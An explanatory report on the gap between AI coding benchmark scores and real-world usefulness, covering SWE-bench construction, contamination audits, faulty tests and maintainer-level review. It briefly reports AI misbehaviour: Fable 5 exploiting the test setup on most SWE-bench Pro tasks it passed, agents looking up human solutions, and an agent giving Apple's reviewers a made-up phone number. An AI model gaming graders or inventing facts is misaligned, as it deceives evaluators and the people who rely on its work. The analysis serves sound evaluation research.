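# Whether high AI benchmark scores translated into real-world task performance after 2024

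## What benchmark scores showed and what skeptics said about them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that laboratories publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and that companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. From the end of 2024 to late 2026, scores on tests of coding, knowledge and office work rose very fast. Researchers who measured people at their jobs often found much smaller gains, and in one trial in early 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

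People disagree about what this gap means. The tests may have overstated the models' abilities, or the models may be able to do the work but something else prevents them from doing it in practice. To judge between these explanations, we need to know something about what a score consists of. Coding is the best place to learn this, because researchers have tested AI on programming far more than on any other kind of work.

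### From a bug report to a score

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, is built from bug reports and fixes for open-source software on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A user who runs into a bug describes it in a post called an issue. Someone then submits a fix as a pull request (PR), a proposed change to the project. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the PR and decides whether to merge it into the code. Careful contributors also add unit tests, short programs that run one piece of the code and check its answer.

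Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, and that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. In each one, a model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to write its own fix. The original human fix, used as a reference, changes about 33 lines on average. Claude 2, the strongest model tested, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose the files for it to read, and 4.8% when it received exactly the files that the human had edited.

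Some of those failures had little to do with the models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each. OpenAI removed any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of them. The most common complaint, on 61.1% of tasks, was that the tests might reject a correct solution. In one such task, a user of the scikit-learn library reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the repaired function to print a warning with the exact wording the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the models never saw. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard benchmark.

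One example of a task the screeners liked comes from sympy, a Python library for algebra. The issue is titled "kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment". When a user passes the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" to the function kernS, which should turn it into a mathematical expression, the program crashes because it tries to read a variable that has no value yet. An AI model gets the issue and the sympy code, and has to find the function, work out why the variable is empty, and edit the file.

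A model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives it tools, instructions and memory. A model that uses such tools to run commands, edit files and work through many steps toward a goal is called an agent. The research institute Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, uses a simple scaffold. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the agent takes one action at a time, such as a search or an edit, and sees the output before choosing the next. It has a command line, a text editor and a tool for applying changes. Epoch AI cuts off internet access and deletes the project's history after the issue so that the agent can't look up the human answer.

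When the agent stops, a grading program tests its work. For the sympy task, the program runs a test that the agent has not seen, which checks that kernS now turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the right expression. That test failed before the human fix and passed after it, so a pass means that the agent has fixed the bug. The program also runs older tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to check that the agent has not broken anything else. The agent resolves a task only if it passes every test in both groups, and its score is the percentage of the 500 tasks that it resolves.

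Anyone can easily repeat automated grading on every new model, but nobody reads the code, so an awkward or badly documented fix counts as much as an elegant one. On a small set of tasks, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found that agents often wrote working code that could not be used without changes, which it attributed to problems with test coverage, formatting and general code quality (METR, 2025).

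The 500 tasks are also small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the screeners thought an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Nearly half of the 500 come from a single project, the web framework Django, and 87% are bug fixes, with few new features. Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects without help. That would be a real accomplishment, but software engineering covers much more. Raykar (2025), a programmer, wrote on the blog of the software firm nilenso that a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench does not get 80% of his own requests right at the first attempt, because his requests are messier.

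### How far the scores rose

A percentage has a ceiling, and a benchmark near its ceiling says little about which model is better. METR's answer is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Skilled people first do a large set of tasks, so that each task has a human completion time t. The AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success:

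p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here a is the model's general strength and b is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length t at which a − b·log t equals zero. A horizon of one hour means the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. It does not mean that the model works for an hour or can do everything a person does in an hour.

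METR's formula assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. This makes the models look slightly better than they were in the early part of METR's curve, but the part that matters here, from early 2025 on, is almost entirely above 30 minutes.

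The table below uses AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, for office work. The AutomationBench figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The earlier time horizon comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and the later one from METR's May 2026 tracker. Anthropic reported the later SWE-bench figure when it presented Claude Mythos Preview.

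| Measure | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks resolved | 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026) |
| AutomationBench, business workflows | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, autumn 2026) | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn 2026) |

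The rows are not equally useful as evidence. AutomationBench compares two companies' models from the same season, so it shows the level models have reached on office work but no long-term trend. METR's entry is a lower bound because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. The SWE-bench scores come from different scaffolds, which can change results considerably. Brand and Denain note that Claude 3.7 went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o from 23% to 33.2% with a better one. The widest gap in their comparison is for R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and, by DeepSeek's own report, 57.6% with a different scaffold. When Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly for the same models. Still, the DeepSeek gap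 is about 25 points, while the table shows a rise of 60 points from a starting score that already used the best scaffold OpenAI tried. Much of that rise probably has other causes, whether abler models or models trained on the answers.

OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after an audit found leaked answers and faulty tests. Harder benchmarks replaced it, and scores on those rose too. On FrontierSWE v2, a newer test of coding agents, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% in November 2026, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1.

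The newest evidence is more mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's latest round of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. For example, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This report is secondhand and gives few numbers. If it is right, the gap between checkable tasks and judgment now appears in the best-known measurement of AI progress, whereas earlier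 it was visible only outside the benchmarks.

### What the skeptics said before mid-2025

People who distrusted benchmark scores in 2024 and early 2025 held quite different views, though the press often presents them as one camp. Evidence against one of these views may not weaken another.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubted that the models reason at all. In his October 2024 essay *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, he discussed an experiment by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They had rewritten grade-school math problems with new names and numbers, and the models' scores varied. When they added an irrelevant sentence, accuracy fell by as much as 65%. Marcus saw this as confirming his argument, which he had made since the late 1990s, that neural networks do well near the examples they have learned from and break down further away. He concluded that no one could build reliable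 agents on such a foundation. His claim is the boldest of the group because it implies that more of the same technology will not fix the problem.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, asked the narrower question of whether success on a test proves the general ability the test is named after. In 2024, she and Martha Lewis published an experiment on letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Earlier work had reported that language models solve these about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell gave the same puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, which they spelled out for the solver. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse. The earlier result therefore overstated how general the ability was. Mitchell left open whether the models reason in some other sense.

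In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill on a task with enough training data, so a high score says little about intelligence, which he defined as efficiency in learning new skills. His own benchmark, ARC, consists of small coloured-grid puzzles, each with a rule the solver has not seen before. Language models did badly on it for years, and GPT-4o reached only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet wrote that this was a genuine advance in adapting to new tasks, but that o3 was not a general intelligence and still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

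In an August 2024 essay on AI companies' turn toward products, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished capability from reliability. A system that does a task correctly nine times out of ten is capable of it, but a travel agent or accountant with that record would soon lose their job. They also doubted that the methods that get a system to 90% would get it to 100%. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they accepted that capabilities might keep improving quickly but argued that the effects would arrive slowly, because companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change their habits and rules. They expected these steps to move at different speeds and the whole process to take decades.

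A 94% score on a new, uncontaminated test would count against Marcus's claim, satisfy Mitchell on that one skill, and leave Narayanan and Kapoor's argument unaffected. Whether the skeptics were right therefore depends on which claim is meant.

### Three claims and how to test them

Apart from the disagreement about thinking, the skeptics make three claims: that benchmark scores don't measure the skill they are meant to measure, that the skill doesn't carry over to real work, and that usefulness rises more slowly than scores. Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others.

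One objection to benchmark scores is that they measure something other than the named skill. The usual explanation is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. This suspicion is reasonable for SWE-bench because every task is on a public website together with its solution. A test can also reward habits that help only on the test. The objection would gain support if a model recited the reference solution, or if its score dropped when researchers reworded the tasks or replaced them with new ones of equal difficulty. A score that held on new or private tasks would count against it. Jimenez and colleagues tried a version of this check by comparing tasks from before and after the start of 2023. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, which they took as a promising sign. At success rates that low, the comparison can reveal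 very little, and it doesn't cover the models of 2026, which had years more of public code to learn from.

Benchmarks can also understate what models can do. GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench with the best scaffold and 33.2% of the verified set. Easier tasks don't account for the whole rise, because OpenAI found that GPT-4o did better on the verified set at each level of difficulty. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in both directions. Tasks precise enough to grade automatically can also be trained for, which raises scores. An agent that could do the job may also fail because of a website's robot check or a limit on the number of requests, which lowers them. Evidence that a benchmark is faulty is therefore not enough to conclude that models are worse than their scores.

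Some skeptics said that skill on benchmarks does not carry over to real work. Even if a score accurately reflects a model's ability to fix small, well-described bugs in public Python projects, the model may still struggle with vague requests in a company's private code, which has its own conventions. Comparing the same agent's results on the benchmark and on a fair sample of ordinary work would test this claim. A large drop would support it, and a small one would count against it.

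Two company benchmarks from 2026 show how hard it is to compare benchmark scores with real-world performance well. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* tested agents on private code licensed from real businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best agent, Claude Code running Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of the tasks. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* tested agents on 65 of the data company's own merged pull requests, nearly all from a codebase with 17 million lines of non-test code, mostly Java and C++. An agent running Opus 5 solved 62 of them.

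The 39% and 95% figures measure different things. Snowflake gave each agent three attempts at a task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, which is generous and not how most people use such a tool. Its agents could also use instructions that its engineers keep in the code for them. The agent that solved 62 tasks was Snowflake's own product, so the company had an interest in the result. Specific Labs used only ten tasks, and a hand-picked set that small can be unusually hard or easy by chance. A comparison within Snowflake's data may be more useful. Agents passed 80% of trials on changes in Java alone and 55% on changes that spanned Java and C++. That is a real drop, though far from a collapse, on a feature of large companies' code that SWE-bench lacks.

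For most occupations, there are still few benchmark results that could translate into real-world performance. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched the tasks of 43 agent benchmarks to the US government's catalogue of occupations. The tasks are concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management, where by their estimate 88% of the work is digital, gets 1.4% of the examples. They attribute this to researchers building tests where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check. A language model did the matching, though human annotators agreed with it about nine times in ten. If they are right, we would learn little from even perfect scores on today's benchmarks about how well agents could do the daily work of a manager or a lawyer.

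**Usefulness rises more slowly than scores.** This claim can hold even if the models are useful at every date. Testing it takes at least two measurements of usefulness, such as hours saved, changes merged or products shipped, made the same way at different times and compared with the scores. The claim gains support if usefulness stays flat while scores double, and loses support if usefulness climbs in step or lags and then catches up. Such paired measurements are scarce, but Ramez Naam, a technology writer, claims to have found some in data from inside OpenAI and Google. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that real work is falling further behind the forecasts.

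Some arithmetic shows why the two curves need not match. Suppose a task takes a developer T hours by hand. Checking the AI's attempt takes c hours, and the attempt is good with probability p; if it is bad, the developer throws it away and starts over. The average time with AI is then c + (1 − p)T. Dividing by T and subtracting one gives the change in completion time:

c/T − p

A negative result means the work goes faster with AI. If checking takes half as long as doing the task, a 33% success rate increases the developer's time by 17%, and a 94% success rate cuts it by 44%. If checking takes as long as doing the task, AI never saves time and breaks even only at a 100% success rate. This calculation is crude because it leaves out the time spent writing instructions and the value of a half-right attempt. But it shows that a benchmark can supply at most one of the two numbers needed, the success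 rate, and only if the tasks at work resemble those on the test.

### The rival explanation

Another explanation for the gap is that benchmarks measure a real ability, but its use is limited by things outside the model's ability. Four limits recur: quality standards that no test checks, context that the model never receives, users who have not learned what to ask for or what to trust, and organizations whose other steps (review, approval, sales) take as long as ever. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption fits this explanation well, which is another reason to be wary of dividing people into skeptics and believers.

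Researchers can test whether a model's skill fails to carry over or its surroundings hold it back by keeping the model the same and changing the surroundings. They can give it the style guide and past discussions, have an experienced user direct it, or have a reviewer return its work with comments. Evaluators call this elicitation. If people then accept the model's work, its surroundings were the limit, and if it still fails, it lacks the ability. Researchers can also keep the surroundings the same and switch to a newer model. If the newer model does better, the older one was at least part of the problem.

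The two accounts overlap at one point. The scikit-learn test required a warning in wording that the maintainers had chosen elsewhere and no solver could have guessed, so that failure is plainly one of context. But a good developer might well have asked the maintainers. No experiment can settle whether finding out what people want is part of the skill of software engineering or something the employer should supply. Someone who counts it as part of the skill will see a lack of ability where someone else sees a badly briefed worker.

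A 2026 trial illustrates where the obstacles can lie. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting the app through review. The agent succeeded, but needed one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also gave Apple's reviewers a made-up telephone number.

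## Leaked answers and faulty tests in coding benchmarks

The skeptics' first claim is that scores measure something other than the named skill. For coding benchmarks, this claim rests mainly on contamination, which raises scores because a model can remember a fix instead of working it out. Faulty tests mostly lower scores by rejecting fixes that work, but some are too weak and raise scores by accepting fixes that don't. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) calls these errors over-rejection and over-acceptance. A benchmark can have all three problems at once, so their net effect on its scores depends on the size of each.

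### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit to determine whether the models or the tasks were responsible. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

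Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% were flawed, meaning that their tests or description made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for the most capable person or model. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details missing from the description. One task is to improve pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests import a function called get_annotation. The description doesn't mention that name, so an equivalent solution with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. A sympy task describes one bug, but the original human fix dealt with three, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

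OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. Tests that reject correct fixes cause failures, so they should be more common among those tasks than among the other 362, whose tests o3 could pass consistently.

Some of those 362 tasks may be faulty too. The engineers did not review them, and a search that starts from failures won't find tests that accept wrong solutions. O3 may also have passed some badly described tasks because it had memorized the answers. The 16% is therefore better read as a minimum. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

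### What the models remembered

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new Django setting called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 could see the golden patch (the original human fix) and had 15 turns to draw out details. Each of the three models could reproduce the golden patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the corrected rule for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.

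This evidence is less decisive than it looks. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recite. In the most striking example, Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, but the fix had deleted that comment, so Claude could have seen it in the older code without seeing the fix. Django is also popular public software, and a model that knows how it works today will know many of the fixes, as an experienced Django developer would. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility that OpenAI had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, although OpenAI's own model was among those it caught reciting tasks.

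According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that models recalled the locations of files in SWE-bench tasks up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files outside the benchmark. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that models in the same study also reproduced golden patches far more often than matched code from elsewhere. The models therefore seem to know the benchmark unusually well, though the 53% figure suggests that much of this recall comes from ordinary familiarity with public code.

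Some tasks include the answer, so a model can find it without having seen it in training. *Cross-Context Verification* also cites Aleithan and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the issue or its comments already contained the solution for 32.67% of successful patches. Using such a hint isn't cheating, but it makes the task easier than the score implies.

### How many points leaked answers are worth

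For *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately contaminated a small model by training it on 10,000 ordinary examples plus the complete contents of six mathematics and science benchmarks, repeated three times. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. Even this heavy exposure raised the average by only about 11 points, although a larger model might memorize more.

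The best estimate for real coding scores comes from *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026). Developers rarely disclose their training data, so *BenchChecker* inferred what it contained. It found rare, hard-to-guess pieces of code that recur within a project, gave the model the beginning of each, and checked whether the model completed them exactly. Enough exact completions are strong evidence that the project was in the training data. It treated a task as leaked if the project appeared to have been in the training data and its code still contained the human fix when that data ended. On three open models whose training data is known, this method ranked a leaked task above a clean one about nine times in ten.

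For GPT-5, this left 149 clean tasks out of 500. An agent running GPT-5 solved 96 of them (64.4%), compared with 359 of the full set (71.8%). Scores for the ten best entries on the leaderboard fell by 5% to 12% of their original values.

Part of GPT-5's 7.4-point drop is probably due to the clean tasks being harder. Tasks that would take a person more than an hour make up 15% of the clean part, compared with 9% of the full benchmark. If the agent had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, it would have scored 68.7% on the clean tasks. Difficulty therefore accounts for about three points of the drop, leaving about four attributable to leaked answers. The team found larger relative drops, of at least a fifth, on tasks of one to four hours, but for GPT-5 this means it solved five of 21 tasks instead of the seven expected from its earlier success rate.

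Leaked tasks inflated the scores of older models more than those of newer ones. Removing them cut GPT-4's best result from 22.4% to 12.9%, but the best 2025 result only from 78.8% to 74.7%. The rise between the two results is 62 points on the clean tasks and 56 on the full benchmark, so leaked answers cannot explain it. The comparison is rough because the set of clean tasks differs from model to model. The analysis by Wu and colleagues also covers submissions only up to October 2025 and misses leaks through issue descriptions and online discussions.

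### Signs of more leakage in 2026

Newer models may rely more heavily on familiar tasks. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 coding tasks that the company Datacurve wrote from scratch and never added to the public projects. Its graders check how the program behaves rather than how the fix is written. It was designed to avoid both leaked answers and narrow tests. The researchers Lo and Lo then changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and adapted the tests to match.

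*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats their comparison with the same scaffold for both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. A developer can cause such a drop without training on the test, for example by training on many similar tasks. The altered tasks may also be harder. Either way, the score on the original tasks was a poor guide to the score on slightly different ones, as the skeptics would predict.

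The same paper reports more direct signs of recall on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a command line. While solving tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules that existed only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When the researchers asked both models to list the instructions they had received for each task, Kimi K3.1 Pro included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. For a task that called for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, it listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. That example is weak evidence by itself, since music textbooks give standard ranges. The counts also depend on an AI judge. The increase from one task to nine while the models were solving tasks is harder to dismiss.

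Leakage also varies widely between developers. The same researchers looked at four public base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. After answering a question from HumanEval, an older set of short programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions and their solutions in order, including a typing error. When the researchers marked every leaked answer as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, from first place among the four to last. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points. These drops are upper limits on how much leakage raised the scores, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorized.

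### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the AI safety organization CAIS, describes it as a harder test, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had found some leaked answers in SWE-bench Pro too, but they were rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution from memory.

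Five months later, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined them, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the 731 public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the categories that the agents had flagged. The 30% estimate is OpenAI's own and depends on which tasks the filter flagged.

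Some of the faults are familiar, such as descriptions that omit what the tests require and tests that demand particular details. Other descriptions point the model toward the wrong behavior, and some tests have coverage too low to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers saw low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%.

By the engineers' figures, about 25% of the benchmark's tasks, not counting those with low coverage, are broken in ways that should make them harder to pass honestly. A model that failed all of those tasks could score only about 75%, so the best model, at 80.3%, must have passed some of them through luck, good guesses about what the maintainers wanted, or access to the answers. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on small matched sets of SWE-bench Pro tasks, Anthropic's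 Fable 5 exploited the test setup in 73% of the tasks it passed, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures

OpenAI's first audit looked for correct work that the tests rejected. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for incorrect patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They added tests for lines of code that the old tests never ran, and tests to catch plausible but wrong fixes that they had generated. The stricter tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

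Stricter tests can introduce new faults. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the tests Yu and colleagues added for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the golden patch. They revised or removed those tests before the main comparison, and classified 100 of the 2,184 rejected patches by hand. The one-in-five figure is therefore an estimate that depends on their tests being right, but it is much larger than what Wu and colleagues attribute to leaked answers.

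Similar grading errors affect computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs. A script usually grades them by checking a web address, a text field or the final state of the machine. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models judged every run, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The team concluded that 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%) should not have been counted as failures. In 16 of them, the agent had done the task but the script rejected it. The other seven tasks were impossible, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual computer with no battery. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the judge.

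Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their study doesn't count wrong passes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a small check that gives some idea of how common they are. An expert rechecked 30 runs that human annotators had labelled successful and found that eight (27%) had failed. In one, the agent had to pick a product whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it picked one with a mobile screenshot. The 27% figure is very uncertain because the check covered only 30 runs and used human rather than automatic labels.

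Most audits begin with failures, because a surprising failure prompts investigation while a wrong pass looks like any other pass. This probably makes wrong passes look rarer than they are. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in the study's own grader, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. The team had first blamed the model for all but one of the faults.

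The difference matters because the two errors don't cancel out. Let s be the recorded score, w the share of passes that are wrong, and f the share of failures where the agent had in fact done the task. The corrected score is

s(1 − w) + (1 − s)f

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of recorded passes are wrong (w), as in *SWE-ABS*, and 10.7% of recorded failures are correct (f), as in the computer-use study. A recorded score of 50% then becomes 45%, and a recorded score of 90% becomes 73%. The drop is larger at high scores because there are more passes that could be wrong and fewer failures that could be correct. Tests that reject correct work were a good reason to think better of 2024 models, but correcting for them adds little to the score of a model that already passes 90% of tasks.

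### How far the first claim holds

The most useful results for judging the claim compare the same model or agent under different conditions. The first and third rows appear to concern the same leaderboard entry.

| Model or entry | What changed | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified entry of 2025 | Likely leaked tasks removed | 78.8% | 74.7% | Wu and colleagues |
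| GPT-5 | Likely leaked tasks removed | 71.8% | 64.4% | Wu and colleagues |
| Top SWE-bench Verified entry | Stricter tests | 78.8% | 62.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Altered DeepSWE tasks | 75.8% | 62.5% | *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Altered DeepSWE tasks | 83.8% | 68.0% | *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* |

Published coding benchmark scores are too high, as skeptics argued. For the best models of 2025, leaked answers probably account for four to eight points and weak tests for perhaps 15 more, though these estimates may overlap because the same task can have both problems. The models still earned most of their scores without help from either, and their scores on tasks without these problems rose at least as fast as their published scores. The stronger claim that the scores mostly measure memory is therefore wrong.

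Low scores on newer benchmarks add little evidence that leaked answers or faulty tests distorted earlier scores. The best model scored 41.2% on *SWE-Bench ProMax*, whose tests were reviewed by hand, but its tasks involve changes to 11.4 files on average, so the lower score may only reflect harder work. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), the solutions that passed looked little like the reference solutions, which is some evidence that the models were not reproducing memorized answers.

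The claim that leaked answers inflated scores is strongest for the rise from about 81% to 94% on SWE-bench Verified. If the 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed were impossible to pass, no model could score above 84%. Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% would mean that it passed at least 50 of them. Some of those passes may come from good guesses about a project's conventions, and Anthropic may have repaired some tests. *SWE Atlas* reports that Anthropic left tasks with signs of memorization out of its headline figures for Claude Opus 4.7. A private test set is a better way to compare two models that both score above 85%. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, for instance, keeps 76 of its 100 newly written tasks secret.

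## Code that passes tests but that maintainers would not accept

A benchmark with no leaked answers and faultless tests could still overstate how useful a model is, because maintainers also expect a pull request to be readable, follow the project's conventions, and include documentation and its own tests. Automated grading like SWE-bench's doesn't check for these. Two studies measured how much this matters by comparing automated grading with holistic review, in which a person judges whether the work as a whole is usable as delivered.

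### Eighteen tasks from two demanding projects

The smaller of the two, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library of about eight million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines. The issues came from METR's early-2025 trial of experienced developers, in which people who maintain the projects took between 20 minutes and four hours on each, and 1.3 hours on average. All 18 had unit tests written by the original human author.

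The agent ran in a simple scaffold. It received the issue, a copy of the project from before the human fix, and instructions to test its work, run any formatting checks the project had, and submit a pull request. It never saw the human author's tests. When METR ran those tests on the agent's code, 38% of runs passed all of them, with a margin of error of 19 points. This excludes several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

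The reviewers then took one random run per task and examined 15 of these runs by hand (they had no time for the other three). They assessed whether the project could merge each PR without substantial further work. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests, but none was fit to merge.

| Problem | 11 PRs that failed the tests | 4 PRs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
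| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Linting is an automatic check for style and likely mistakes. Four PRs passed, so each one counts for 25% and the percentages are very rough. But apart from problems with the core function, the PRs that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. All 15 PRs had at least three of the five problems.

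One of the four PRs, for example, was for an issue in stdlib that asked for a function called sliceGraphemeClusters. A grapheme cluster is whatever a reader would see as one character, even if the computer stores it in several pieces. The emoji of a family, for instance, consists of separate figures joined together. The function should take a text, a start and an end, and return the characters in between without splitting any of them. Given a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, with start 1 and end 2, it should return the pizza, because counting begins at zero.

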